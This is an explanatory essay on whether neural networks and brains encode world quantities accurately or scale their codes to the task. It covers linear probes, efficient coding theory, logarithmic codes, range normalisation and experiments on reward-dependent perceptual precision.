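# Do neural representations encode accurate world states or features scaled to the task?

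## What could it mean for a network to represent the world accurately?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters so that the function does well at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph, steering a robot or predicting the next word of a text. The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers between input and output. Researchers often find that these numbers carry information about what the input depicts or describes, such as how far away an object is, how large a number is, or whether a statement is true. A pattern of activity inside a network that carries information about something is a representation of it. Brains contain representations in the same sense, and much of the theory on the subject comes from neuroscience and the psychology of perception.

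A representation can be accurate in the way a good map or thermometer is. It can also suit the task by being more precise where the task needs it, using a scale that depends on what else is present, or leaving out differences that don't affect performance. Theories of how a perceptual system with limited capacity should allocate its precision predict codes shaped by the task, but theories of systems that have to serve many tasks give reasons to expect much of that accuracy anyway. These views seem to conflict partly because "accurate" covers several properties, and a code can have some of them without the others.

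### Activations, probes and interventions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers the previous layer produced, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations.

A world quantity is a property of the situation behind the input that one can define without referring to the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* The world is a real living room, the input is a camera image, the output is a set of motor commands, and the world quantity is the robot's place on a floor plan. The floor plan leaves out nearly everything about the room, and any world model in their sense is a similar simplification, so a claim of accuracy always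 concerns some chosen quantity. They also distinguish having a world model from performing well. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but they see little point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

To find out what a layer holds, researchers commonly train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a world quantity from the activations. Most probes are linear. If **a** is the list of activations and s the world quantity, the probe's prediction is

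ŝ = **w** · **a** + b,

a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The researcher gathers many inputs with known values of s, chooses the weights **w** and the constant b to make the squared errors small, and checks the predictions on fresh inputs. The usual score is the share of the variance of s that the probe predicts, here called forward R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²,

where s̄ is the average of s. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means that the probe does no better than someone who guesses the average every time. A quantity that a probe can recover is decodable. Researchers keep probes simple because a sufficiently complicated one could work out the answer by itself, though even a linear probe can succeed on a random, untrained network with enough features, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*,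 warn.

In an intervention, unlike in probing, the researcher changes an activation, runs the remaining layers and observes the effect on the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the sentiment of the review. When the experimenters held that neuron at zero, the network generated text that human labellers judged negative, and when they held it at one, the text was positive. The experiment showed that the sentiment of the output depends on this neuron, although the neuron does not determine which character comes next.

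### Four senses of "accurate"

The technical word for "accurate about the world" is veridical. Let f(s, c) be the number with which a network encodes the value s in context c, where the context is everything present with the item: the range of other values, the earlier conversation, the instruction. (Real codes spread over many activations, but one number is enough to define the terms.)

The code keeps distinctions if different values of s always get different codes. It keeps order if a larger s always gets a larger code, so that one can rank two items by their codes alone. It keeps distances if f has the form αs + β, so that equal differences in s become equal differences in the code. It is the same in every context if f(s, c) does not depend on the context c, so that a single rule for translating codes back into values works everywhere.

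Within one context, a code that keeps distances also keeps order, and a code that keeps order also keeps distinctions. Measurement theory has a similar hierarchy. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts Stevens's argument that inches and centimetres represent length equally legitimately, and his classification of scales by the transformations that turn one legitimate representation into another. A nominal scale allows any one-to-one relabelling, an ordinal scale allows any that preserves order, and an interval scale allows only linear ones. The definition of keeping distances allows a linear rescaling because it would be odd to call a network inaccurate for representing lengths in its own unit.

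Whether a code can be read the same way in every context is a separate question from how much it preserves about s. A code that records only whether s is odd or even can be perfectly stable across contexts yet lose almost everything about s. Neuroscientists use the term "invariance" for this stability. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) defines a response as invariant to another feature if, with the feature of interest held fixed, changes in the response are unrelated to changes in that other feature. In practice, invariance is a matter of degree.

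Invariance is easy to overestimate. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which an experimenter shows a participant apples, records brain activity and looks for a response that represents ripeness. If the red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can discover the mistake only by including a variety of apple that can be ripe while still green. Tests of invariance therefore cover only the features that the experimenter thought to vary.

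### One quantity in three codes

A network could represent a quantity s between 1 and 100 with a single number equal to s/100, ln s / ln 100, or s divided by the largest value in the current context.

| Code | s = 30, largest value 40 | s = 30, largest value 100 | Keeps distances within a context | Reads the same in every context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s/100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| ln s / ln 100 | 0.74 | 0.74 | no | yes |
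| s / largest value | 0.75 | 0.30 | yes | no |

Both s/100 and the logarithmic code preserve all the information about s. If x is the code's value, s is 100x for the first and 100 to the power x for the second. Both also keep the values in order, but they space them differently. Going from 10 to 20 changes s/100 by 0.10, as does going from 80 to 90. The same two steps change the logarithmic code by 0.15 and by less than 0.03. The logarithmic code uses half of its range for the values from 1 to 10. In that code, equal ratios between values, rather than equal differences, correspond to equal distances.

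However, "loses nothing" assumes unlimited precision. Suppose that later layers can only distinguish codes that differ by at least 0.01. With s/100, they can separate every pair of whole numbers. With the logarithmic code, they can only separate values that differ by about 5 per cent or more, so they can distinguish 1 from 2 but not 99 from 100. The choice of curve therefore determines where the code is precise, and under some conditions the logarithmic curve is the best choice.

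The code that divides by the largest value preserves distinctions, order and distances among items in the same context, but it can lose them when codes from different contexts are compared. The value 30 gets the code 0.75 where the maximum is 40 and 0.30 where the maximum is 100. A 75 in the larger range also gets 0.75, so the code doesn't distinguish it from a 30 in the smaller range. The code can also reverse order, since a 60 in the larger range gets 0.60, which is less than the code for 30 in the smaller range. None of this would affect a network whose task is to pick the largest item on display.

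### Four ways of scaling a code to a task

The logarithmic code is an example of fixed compression. It uses the same curve in every context, and that curve gives more of the code's range to some values than to others. This distorts only the distances between values, at least as long as the code is precise enough to distinguish them.

Dividing by the largest value rescales each value to the current context. A common variant, range normalisation, encodes a value s by its position between the lowest and highest values present, (s − min)/(max − min), so the lowest item always gets 0 and the highest always gets 1. With this kind of rescaling, the same value can be encoded differently in different contexts.

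A code can also merge states by representing different states of the world with the same value. If a network's only task is to report whether s exceeds 50, a two-valued code is enough for perfect performance, but it represents 51 and 100 identically. To quantify this loss, Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a response r to a feature s as I(s; r)/H(s), the information that r carries about s as a fraction of the total uncertainty about s. If s is equally likely to be any of a hundred whole numbers, the total uncertainty is about 6.6 bits. The two-valued code carries one bit, so its sensitivity is 0.15. An exact logarithmic code has a sensitivity of 1, because the measure doesn't depend on the distances between values.

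Some authors would nevertheless call the two-valued code accurate. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, counts an encoding as "ecologically veridical" if it merges only states that the system's tasks treat alike. Whether a code qualifies therefore depends on the set of tasks, which separates two states if at least one task that occurs with positive probability treats them differently. If the tasks also include saying whether s is even, the hundred values fall into four classes of 25, which the code must keep apart. If they include naming s exactly, however rarely, the code may not merge any values. For a language model, the tasks are contexts in which to predict the next word or word fragment. Two states of the world that produce the same text in every context are equivalent for it, even if an animal could see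 or smell the difference. This relative standard is reasonable, but it is weaker than requiring a code to keep all distinctions.

In relative coordinates, the code gives a position s relative to a reference point r, as s − r. If a chair stands at 30 on the floor plan and the robot at 20, the code for the chair is 10. If the robot moves to 50, the code is −20. As with rescaling, the same world value gets different codes in different contexts. But the coded distance between two pieces of furniture is the same wherever the robot stands, because subtracting r shifts both positions by the same amount.

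### Information that is present, usable or used

Representation involves both how a code relates to the world and what the rest of the network does with that code. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, organises the literature around the second aspect.

In the most permissive sense, an internal state represents any feature it carries information about. The state and the feature only need to be statistically dependent, so by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

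Information can be present in a form that nothing downstream could use. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but a simple readout can extract it only after several more stages of processing. Those stages can't add information about the object, but they put it in a usable format. Many researchers use linear decodability as a proxy for such a format because they assume that the next layer or brain area can do little more than form weighted sums. The proxy is only as reliable as that assumption, since whether a format is usable depends on what is reading it. An encrypted file, for example, is readable to someone who has the key. Similarly, a network that stores s divided by the largest value in one place and the largest value in another still contains s, but recovering it requires multiplying the two, which a weighted sum can't do. Baker and colleagues also distinguish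 a usable format from useful information. For example, a rat's brain might represent the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form, even though this doesn't help the rat get through the maze.

Information may go unused even when it is useful and in a usable format. Li and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one part of a layer contains a world model but the later layers read only the other part. A probe on the first part would score well even though that part has no effect on the output. Decoding cannot reveal this because it doesn't examine the later layers. Evidence of use normally comes from interventions. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many neurons carry information about direction, but manipulating one particular area of visual cortex changes the monkey's decisions, which ties that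 area to the judgment.

### Reading a probe as a measurement

These distinctions matter most when a probe is used to measure what a model represents as true. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones, then applies it to a new statement in the middle of a long conversation to find out whether the model represents that statement as true. The probe's output can show this only if the network encodes truth the same way in the conversation as it did in the training examples. If the scale of the encoding shifts with the context, the output will change even though nothing has gone wrong in the network. Li and colleagues call representations that hold only for some states of the world "local world models", and they speculate that these are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

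Even if the code were perfectly stable, a probe's output might not match the estimate that the network acts on. The researcher trains the probe to match the true state of the world, so it outputs the best estimate of that state that a simple decoder can extract from the activations. Baker and colleagues discuss a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the incoming image and at first reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's. A probe trained on recordings from this person would therefore learn to undo the flip and report the correct side, even while the hand went to the wrong one.

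## What does the theory of optimal perceptual coding predict?

A nerve cell has a maximum firing rate, and its response to the same stimulus varies, so it can signal only a limited number of distinguishable levels. Efficient coding theory describes how a system with this limit should allocate its precision, given how often each input occurs and how harmful different mistakes are. It specifies when a logarithmic code is best and how far the best code should shift when the goal changes.

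### Barlow's relays and Laughlin's flies

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) considered three possible functions for the relay stations between the sense organs and the brain. Some relays might detect "passwords", stimuli that call for one particular response, such as the small moving objects that frogs snap at. Others might be filters that the rest of the nervous system adjusts. Both functions discard much of the incoming information, and password detection is an extreme case of merging states. Barlow gave most of his attention to the third possibility, that relays remove redundancy, which they can do without losing any information. By redundancy he meant the share of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused.

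Barlow's simplest example has two nerve fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two leaving it. In a short interval each fibre either carries an impulse or doesn't, so there are four possible inputs and 24 ways to pair them one-to-one with outputs. Barlow's rule pairs the most common input with the output that has no impulses and the rarest input with the output that has two. Suppose that neither input fibre fires 80 per cent of the time, both fire 14 per cent, A fires alone 5 per cent and B fires alone 1 per cent. The input then averages 0.34 impulses per interval and the output only 0.21, yet anyone with the table of pairings can recover the input exactly. Barlow compared this to a morning paper that doesn't report last night's sunset, whose readers assume the sun set as usual.

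The code in Barlow's example is efficient because it uses fewer impulses. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* considers a slightly different problem, in which a neuron has a limited range of responses. If the neuron has M distinguishable levels and negligible noise, it can carry at most log₂ M bits about each stimulus, and it reaches that limit only by using every level equally often. It must therefore respond to each stimulus according to its rank among all inputs. A stimulus that exceeds 90 per cent of inputs gets 90 per cent of the maximum response. The response curve is then the cumulative distribution of the inputs, F(s), which is the proportion of inputs that lie below s.

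*A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (Laughlin, 1981) compared this curve with the responses of cells in the fly's eye that receive signals from the photoreceptors. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes his procedure. Laughlin scanned photographs of woodland and lakeside scenes with a detector and blurred the scans to match a fly photoreceptor. For each point, he computed the contrast, which is the difference between its brightness and the local mean, divided by that mean. He then showed flies a light that changed in brightness for a tenth of a second and recorded the cells' responses. The average response approximately followed the cumulative distribution of contrasts in the scenes, although Schaffner and colleagues argue that a somewhat different curve fits better. The agreement is notable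 because the predicted curve was calculated from the photographs alone, with no adjustable parameters.

Laughlin's case combines two ways of scaling a code. Dividing by the local mean rescales brightness to the context and discards the absolute light level. The cumulative curve then compresses the resulting contrasts in a fixed way.

### Where to put a limited number of thresholds

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which an organism must choose between options but can distinguish only a limited number of levels of value. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, showed that the best scale rises steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes are harmful. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, discuss other adaptive models of this kind. A short calculation shows why frequency and harm both matter.

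Let the inputs s lie between 0 and 1 with density f(s). The code has n thresholds, and its response to s is the number of thresholds below s. Let λ(s) be the density of thresholds, scaled so that ∫λ = 1. A short stretch ds then contains nλ(s)ds thresholds, so neighbouring thresholds near s are 1/(nλ(s)) apart.

Two inputs arrive independently, and the task is to pick the larger. The code fails only when both land in the same gap between thresholds, because they then get the same response and the organism has to guess. Both fall in a particular gap near s with probability (f(s)/(nλ(s)))². Adding up over the gaps, and counting half of the guesses as wrong, gives

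P(error) ≈ (1/2n) ∫ f(s)²/λ(s) ds.

This is smallest, subject to ∫λ = 1, when f²/λ² is the same everywhere. Otherwise, moving a threshold from a place where f²/λ² is smaller to one where it is larger would reduce the total. Therefore λ ∝ f, which means thresholds should be densest where inputs are densest. The response curve, ∫λ up to s, is again the cumulative distribution, so under these assumptions the code that carries the most information also makes the fewest discrimination errors.

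Now suppose that s is the value of an option to the organism, so that picking the smaller of two inputs costs the difference between them. Two random points in a gap of width w are w/3 apart on average. Each confusion therefore costs an amount proportional to the width of its gap, and the expected loss is

E(loss) ≈ (1/6n²) ∫ f(s)²/λ(s)² ds.

Now f²/λ³ must be the same everywhere, which gives λ ∝ f^(2/3). Raising f to a power below one flattens it, so some thresholds move from common values to rare ones. This helps because gaps are wide where inputs are rare, and confusing two inputs within a wide gap causes a large loss, even though it seldom happens. Both calculations assume enough thresholds that f hardly changes within a gap.

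If f(s) = 2(1 − s), low values are common and high values rare. Under the first goal, the upper half of the range gets the same share of thresholds as of inputs, (1/2)² or 25 per cent. Under the second goal, λ(s) = (5/3)(1 − s)^(2/3), and the upper half gets (1/2)^(5/3), about 31.5 per cent. The codes are similar enough that each does fairly well at the other's task. By the first formula, the second code makes about 3 per cent more errors than necessary, and by the second formula, the first code loses about 16 per cent more value than necessary. Schaffner and colleagues point out that both goals would lead to evenly spaced thresholds if all inputs were equally common.

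### Logarithmic codes and Weber's law

Suppose instead that the inputs lie between 1 and 100 and their density is proportional to 1/s. Small values are then much more common than large ones, in such a way that equal ratios are equally likely. An input is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 40 and 80. The density is f(s) = 1/(s ln 100), and its cumulative distribution is

F(s) = ∫₁ˢ dt/(t ln 100) = ln s / ln 100,

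which is the logarithmic code. The curve that looked like a distortion of the quantity is therefore the best one for telling such inputs apart.

With n thresholds, the gap around s has width s · ln 100 / n, which is the same percentage of s throughout the range. The smallest distinguishable difference therefore grows in proportion to the magnitude. This is Weber's law, which holds approximately for human judgments of weight, brightness and many other quantities. For example, a person who can just tell 50 grams from 52 can just tell 100 from 104.

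Weber's law depends on the goal of making as few errors as possible as well as on the 1/s distribution. If errors are instead penalised by the difference between the inputs, the same distribution gives λ ∝ s^(−2/3), and the response curve follows the cube root of s. Only about 32 per cent of the thresholds then lie between 1 and 10, compared with 50 per cent in the logarithmic code, and the just distinguishable difference becomes a smaller percentage of s as s grows.

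Weber's law does not establish that the underlying code is logarithmic. A neuron whose average response and noise both grow in proportion to the stimulus magnitude s would produce the same pattern of discrimination with a code that preserves distances between stimuli. Similarly, when researchers look for logarithmic number codes in language models, the spacing of the activations and the precision of the model's answers are separate measurements.

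### Precision as Fisher information

Real neurons give graded, noisy responses, and for these the usual measure of precision is Fisher information. If a response x occurs with probability p(x|s) when the input is s, the Fisher information at s is

J(s) = Σₓ p(x|s) [∂ ln p(x|s)/∂s]².

The Fisher information J(s) is large where a small change in s causes a large relative change in the probabilities of the responses. No unbiased estimate of s can have a variance below 1/J(s). For a response that equals h(s) plus Gaussian noise of constant variance σ², J(s) equals h′(s)²/σ², so precision depends on the slope of the response curve. That slope corresponds to the threshold density λ, so J is proportional to λ².

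Schaffner and colleagues use the power law J(s) ∝ k·f(s)^q, where k represents the total resources available and q represents how strongly precision follows the frequency of the inputs. Since λ ∝ f for avoiding errors and λ ∝ f^(2/3) for avoiding lost value, squaring λ gives q = 2 and q = 4/3, respectively.

*Principles of perceptual representation* describes a more general result by Prat-Carrabin and Woodford. Minimising ∫ f^a/λ^b with the total number of thresholds fixed gives λ ∝ f^(a/(b+1)), so q = 2a/(b+1). The last column below applies this result to f(s) = 2(1 − s).

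| Goal | Quantity to minimise | q | Share of thresholds in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest discrimination errors | ∫ f²/λ | 2 | 25% |
| Most information about s | −∫ f ln λ | 2 | 25% |
| Least value lost through errors | ∫ f²/λ² | 4/3 | 31.5% |
| Smallest squared error when estimating s | ∫ f/λ² | 2/3 | 39.7% |

The bottom row shows that a system that only had to report s as accurately as possible would depart further from the cumulative distribution than a system that maximised reward. A code flatter than the cumulative distribution therefore doesn't show that a system has given up accuracy for something else.

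The exponent q also depends on what limits the system. The values in the table are for a cap on the integral of √J, which corresponds to a fixed number of thresholds. If the cap were on the integral of J, maximising information would give q = 1, which is lower than the table's value for reward. Schaffner and colleagues acknowledge that q depends on more than one factor, and they assume the form of the limit. A measured exponent can therefore identify the goal only if the limit is already known.

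### When the inputs depend on the context

All of these formulas contain f, so the best code changes when the distribution of inputs changes. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) treats this responsiveness to the distribution of stimuli as the main insight of Barlow's hypothesis. If the inputs in some context are equally likely to fall anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, their cumulative distribution is

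r = (s − min)/(max − min),

which is range normalisation. The rule that gives a fixed logarithmic curve for one stable distribution gives a code that rescales with the context when each context has its own range.

*Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) reviews evidence that neurons adapt in this way. In one experiment, the response curve of a visual neuron in the fly became shallower and covered a wider range when the variance of the stimulus increased, and became steeper when it decreased. A system that adapts also has to detect that the distribution has changed, which can conflict with encoding the current input as accurately as possible.

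Divisive normalisation is a related way of rescaling, in which each response depends on the total input to a group of neurons. If neuron i receives the input xᵢ, a common form is

rᵢ = xᵢᵐ / (σᵐ + Σⱼ xⱼᵐ),

where the sum covers the whole group and the constants m and σ set how sharply the responses differ and how much the total matters. With m = 1 and σ = 10, inputs of 30 and 40 produce responses of 0.38 and 0.50. If the second input rises to 100, the response to the unchanged 30 falls to 0.21. Within one display, with m = 1, the responses stay in proportion to the inputs. When σ is much larger than the total, the denominator hardly changes and the code is nearly the same in every context.

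Range normalisation depends only on the lowest and highest values, so adding a value between them leaves the other codes unchanged. In divisive normalisation, any extra input lowers every response.

### Other costs

A brain might minimise energy use as well as encoding error. Firing uses energy, and Koren and Panzeri report that taking this into account moves the best response curve away from the cumulative distribution towards lower firing rates. In a simple model, responses run from 0 to 1 and use energy in proportion to their size. If noise is negligible, the code that carries the most information for a given amount of energy uses response r with a frequency proportional to e^(−μr), where μ is larger when energy is scarcer. For μ = 2, the median input gets a response of about 0.28, compared with 0.5 under the cumulative distribution. The new curve still rises with s and gives every input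 its own response.

Koren and Panzeri also simulated networks of spiking neurons, optimising some for encoding error alone and others for encoding error plus energy. Both kinds tracked their target signals about equally well. In the networks that also had to save energy, the variance of the spike counts across trials was close to their mean, but in the others it was only about half the mean. Two codes can therefore look quite different in recordings even though they are almost equally accurate. Variance is also close to the mean in sensory cortex. The cost function contained no term for spike-count variability, so the match with sensory cortex is some evidence that energy matters.

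Koren and Panzeri also discuss the need to get information to the next group of neurons. In most recordings from cortex, correlated noise between neurons reduces the information the population carries. Yet in mice making perceptual decisions, these correlations were stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones. They attribute this to the short time over which a receiving neuron adds up its inputs, which makes spikes more effective when they arrive together. In one model of this process, moderate correlation maximises the information transmitted. If they are right, the best code for the whole system holds less information than it could, but in a form that the next stage can use more easily.

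A different objective is to keep only what helps to predict the future. *Principles of perceptual representation* formalises this as maximising the information that a response carries about future stimuli, while limiting how much it carries about past ones. Such a code can respond identically to any two histories that lead to the same future. Some efficient codes do nearly the opposite and transmit only what is unpredictable. This variety of objectives makes the theory harder to test than Laughlin's parameter-free curve suggests, because researchers can make many different codes optimal by adding terms to the cost function.

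### Uneven precision and false content

Schaffner and colleagues contrast codes that maximise reward with codes that represent the world as accurately as possible. The contrast is correct by their measure of accuracy, since a code designed for reward produces more discrimination errors. These additional errors do not imply that the code's content is false.

The accuracy-maximising curve for f(s) = 2(1 − s) is h(s) = 1 − (1 − s)². An input of 0.5 produces the response 0.75. A downstream reader that knows the curve computes 1 − √(1 − 0.75) and recovers 0.5. A reader that took the response as the value of s would be wrong, but only because it did not invert the curve. A reader that knows the curve can recover the input in the same way for any one-to-one curve.

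The reader can't recover precision that the code never had. With 100 thresholds, this code can place an input near 0.1 within an interval about 0.006 wide, but an input near 0.9 only within one about 0.05 wide. The reward-maximising code narrows the second interval to about 0.028. With either code, the reader has less precise information about high values, but no reason to mistake 0.9 for 0.6.

A decoder that combines a noisy response with how common each input is will make fewer large errors overall, but its average estimate of a particular input can be slightly biased. Schaffner and colleagues approximate this bias as (1 − 1/q)(1/k) times the slope of 1/f(s)^q. When q is above 1, the bias pushes estimates away from common values towards rarer ones. It shrinks as k grows and would vanish with unlimited resources, so it comes from limited precision.

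Rescaling to the context is harder to undo than fixed compression, because undoing it requires knowing the context as well as the curve. *Principles of perceptual representation* illustrates this with a brightness illusion in which the same disc looks darker on a bright background than on a dark one, because the visual system hasn't fully corrected for the background. Barlow noted that a code that subtracts the average light level also makes it harder to control the pupil, because that control depends on the average.

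The claim that the code keeps the inputs in order is also partly an assumption. The threshold model compares only codes that rise with s, so it can produce only order-preserving codes. This matters when a stimulus such as saltiness is best at a middle value, a case Schaffner and colleagues consider. They assume that the code still represents s and that a later stage computes the estimate's distance from the best value. The optimal code is then less precise near that value than on either side of it, because two options close to it give almost the same reward and confusing them loses little. A code for choosing between foods could go further and represent a food that is too salty in the same way as one that is not salty enough by the same amount. An animal that had to correct the problem couldn't rely on that code, because it wouldn't show whether the animal needed more salt or less.

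### Which assumptions may fail in artificial networks

A trained artificial network usually computes the same activations each time it receives the same input, whereas a neuron's firing varies randomly. Its activations can also be very precise. One common 16-bit format distinguishes 1,024 values between each power of two and the next, and a layer may contain thousands of such numbers. An optimal code therefore offers less benefit. In the example with f(s) = 2(1 − s), changing from the accuracy code to the reward code reduces the loss by about 0.023/n² per choice with n thresholds. That is 0.0002 with ten thresholds and about 0.00000002 with a thousand, which is almost too small to affect training. Schaffner and colleagues imposed the limit on their own artificial networks by adding noise to an encoding layer and penalising the information it carried.

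A large network may still lack capacity if it has to store many quantities in the same layer, where they can interfere with one another much as noise would. But this limit applies to all the quantities together, and it need not take the form of a fixed number of thresholds for each. Energy constraints don't carry over directly either, because an ordinary network incurs no penalty for large activations unless the training objective includes one.

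Researchers can often count how frequently a value occurs in a network's training data, but they can't do the same for the inputs that shaped a fly's evolution. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, however, a fixed curve stays fitted to that data even if the inputs change. For a language model, the relevant f is how often a number appears in text, which may differ greatly from how often the corresponding quantity occurs in the world. Researchers also know the loss that training minimised, whereas they have to guess the goal for a fly. But that loss is calculated from the network's output, so they still have to work out how much an error about s inside the network would add to it.

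## Do brains and small networks rescale their codes when the task changes?

An experimenter can test whether a code depends on the goal by keeping the inputs the same and changing only what counts as success. Laughlin's recordings from flies can't show this because he made them in a single setting. Schaffner and colleagues used those recordings to motivate experiments on people in which the goal changes.

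Schaffner and colleagues compared the average responses of six fly cells with two curves. One was the cumulative distribution of contrasts, which minimises discrimination errors, and the other was a flatter curve that minimises lost value. The flatter curve matched the responses almost perfectly, with no adjustable parameters. They call this result anecdotal. It assumes that food is worth more to a fly the higher its contrast, and nobody knows how contrast and food value are related for flies.

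The match is also consistent with a goal other than reward. Suppose the cells only have to support an estimate of the contrast, and the penalty for an error of size e is e^p. The best density of thresholds is then proportional to f^(1/(1+p)). For p = 1/2 this is f^(2/3), the same density that minimises lost value. Park and Pillow had already found, without assuming anything about food, that p = 1/2 fits the fly data best.

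### Choosing the more diagonal grating

In the main experiments, participants saw two striped patches, called gratings, for 0.6 seconds and chose the one closer to a 45-degree diagonal. Under the accuracy rule, a correct choice earned 15 Swiss francs and a wrong one earned nothing. Under the reward rule, the payment depended on the chosen grating and rose from 1 franc for a horizontal or vertical grating to 46 francs for a perfect diagonal. The gratings had the same distribution under both rules,

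f(s) ∝ 1/(1.85 − cos 4s),

where s is the angle to the nearest horizontal or vertical. Horizontal gratings were therefore about 3.4 times as common as diagonal ones, which roughly matches edges in natural scenes. The experimenters also adjusted the difficulty for each participant. Median accuracy was 77 per cent under both rules and the median payoffs were nearly equal, so differences in success or pay are unlikely to explain the results.

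In the power law for precision, k·f(s)^q, the accuracy rule favours q = 2, which makes precision about 11 times as high for horizontals as for diagonals. The reward rule favours q = 4/3, which lowers the ratio to about 5. A general gain in sensitivity to gratings would raise k and leave q unchanged, improving precision at every angle. The experiment can therefore distinguish such a gain from a shift of precision towards diagonals.

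Schaffner and colleagues fitted k and q separately to early and late training trials. Under the reward rule, k did not change detectably, but q fell by 0.29 ± 0.15. By the end, q was 0.38 ± 0.14 lower than under the accuracy rule. This difference was in the predicted direction and just over half the predicted size of 2/3.

Participants had little to gain from this shift. If both gratings came independently from f, the accuracy-maximising code would lose only about 6 per cent more value through errors than the best code. It is surprising that such a small incentive changed perception. Participants might instead have tried harder when a grating looked diagonal, because those trials paid more.

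### Perception, readout or attention

Choices alone can't show whether people saw diagonals more precisely or only used the same information differently. So before and after training, participants did a separate task in which they saw one grating and rotated another to match it. If reward training shifts precision, the matches should become less variable for diagonals and slightly more variable near horizontals and verticals. A general gain in sensitivity would make all matches less variable. The results showed the predicted shift in precision, with a 4 per cent posterior probability that the true effect ran the other way.

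In experiment 1, each of 25 people trained under both payment rules, on different days. In experiment 2, each of 61 people trained under one rule (30 under the reward rule) and saw gratings in only the upper or lower half of the screen. They then did the matching task in both halves. Early visual areas process different parts of the visual field separately, so a change there should affect only the trained positions, whereas a change in a general decision rule should also affect the untrained ones.

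Reward training changed the pattern of variability only at the trained positions, and accuracy training didn't produce that change at trained or untrained positions. The posterior probability of an effect in the opposite direction was again 4 per cent, both for the effect of position and the difference between the training groups. The results agree, but each is only moderately strong.

The design makes a single readout shared by all positions an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't exclude a readout that learns separately for each position. It also rules out a general increase in attention to the trained positions, which should have made people more precise at every angle there. It doesn't rule out learned attention to diagonals at those positions, which would produce results like the ones observed. Schaffner and colleagues regard attention as one way the brain might change its early code,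 rather than as a rival explanation. But it still matters whether the code itself has changed permanently or attention temporarily adjusts an otherwise stable code.

The brain imaging comes from a different task, so it doesn't resolve this. Schaffner and colleagues reanalysed Castegnetti and colleagues' scans of people considering how to use objects in imagined survival situations. Activity patterns in early visual areas and an object-recognition area reflected how useful an object was for the current goal. Schaffner and colleagues say this supports the general idea of goal-dependent codes but not their quantitative theory. They don't conclude that these areas discard objective features of the objects.

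### Freezing the encoder of a small network

In an artificial network, an experimenter can hold the code fixed and retrain only the readout. Schaffner and colleagues built networks for the grating task in which both images passed through the same encoder, which reduced each image to four noisy numbers. A layer of 20 units then combined the results to choose between the gratings. Training minimised

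expected loss + β × information in the encoder,

where the constant β sets the cost of information. The expected loss counted either errors or the value lost through errors.

Networks trained for reward had more Fisher information about diagonals and less about horizontals than networks trained for accuracy. The experimenters then froze the encoder of a network trained for accuracy and retrained its later layers for reward. This network lost more value than one trained for reward from the start, however large they made the later layers. The difference disappeared when they let the encoder change too. They matched discrimination accuracy across the networks, so the extra loss came from which errors the network made rather than how many.

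This result means that the readout alone can't explain the networks' best performance, because a later layer can't recover precision that a noisy encoder has already lost. The result doesn't show that people's brains adapt in the same place, or that the same would hold for an encoder without noise, where a sufficiently flexible readout could recover every distinction.

The encoder shifted its precision towards diagonals even when the experimenters penalised information only in the decision layer. A limit on information late in a network can therefore shape representations earlier in it.

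The analysis measured the code only along the scale from horizontal to diagonal, so it doesn't show whether the networks could distinguish gratings at 30 and 60 degrees, which are equally diagonal and treated alike by the task. The reallocation of precision is well documented in these networks, but whether they also merge such gratings is an open question.

### Neurons that encode value

The orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, contains neurons whose firing reflects how much an animal values an offer. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between two juices offered in varying amounts. The experimenters infer from its choices how much of one juice is worth a given amount of the other, so they can express both offers on a single scale of value.

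Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. If they adapted fully, they would fire at their lowest rate for the lowest value on offer and at their highest rate for the highest, which is called range normalisation. If these rates differ by 10 spikes per second, each unit of value adds 5 spikes per second when the values run from 0 to 2, but only 1 when they run from 0 to 10. A general increase in sensitivity can't explain the adaptation, because the neurons become less sensitive when the range widens.

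The shape of the response hardly changes. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) found in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* that responses stay nearly linear even when the code that yields the most reward is strongly curved. The responses don't follow the cumulative distribution of the offers either. These neurons seem to adjust the slope of a nearly linear response rather than fit the best curve to each distribution. Rustichini and colleagues argue that, among linear codes, the one that adapts to the range of offers yields the most reward.

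Adaptation creates a problem for the readout. Suppose that juice A ranges in value from 0 to 2 and juice B from 0 to 10, and that the relevant neurons fire at 8 spikes per second above their minimum for both offers. With the slopes above, A is worth 1.6 and B is worth 8, but a circuit that picked the higher rate couldn't tell them apart. Yet the monkeys' preferences between juices don't change with the ranges, so Rustichini and colleagues infer that the decision circuit's readout also changes to compensate for the adaptation.

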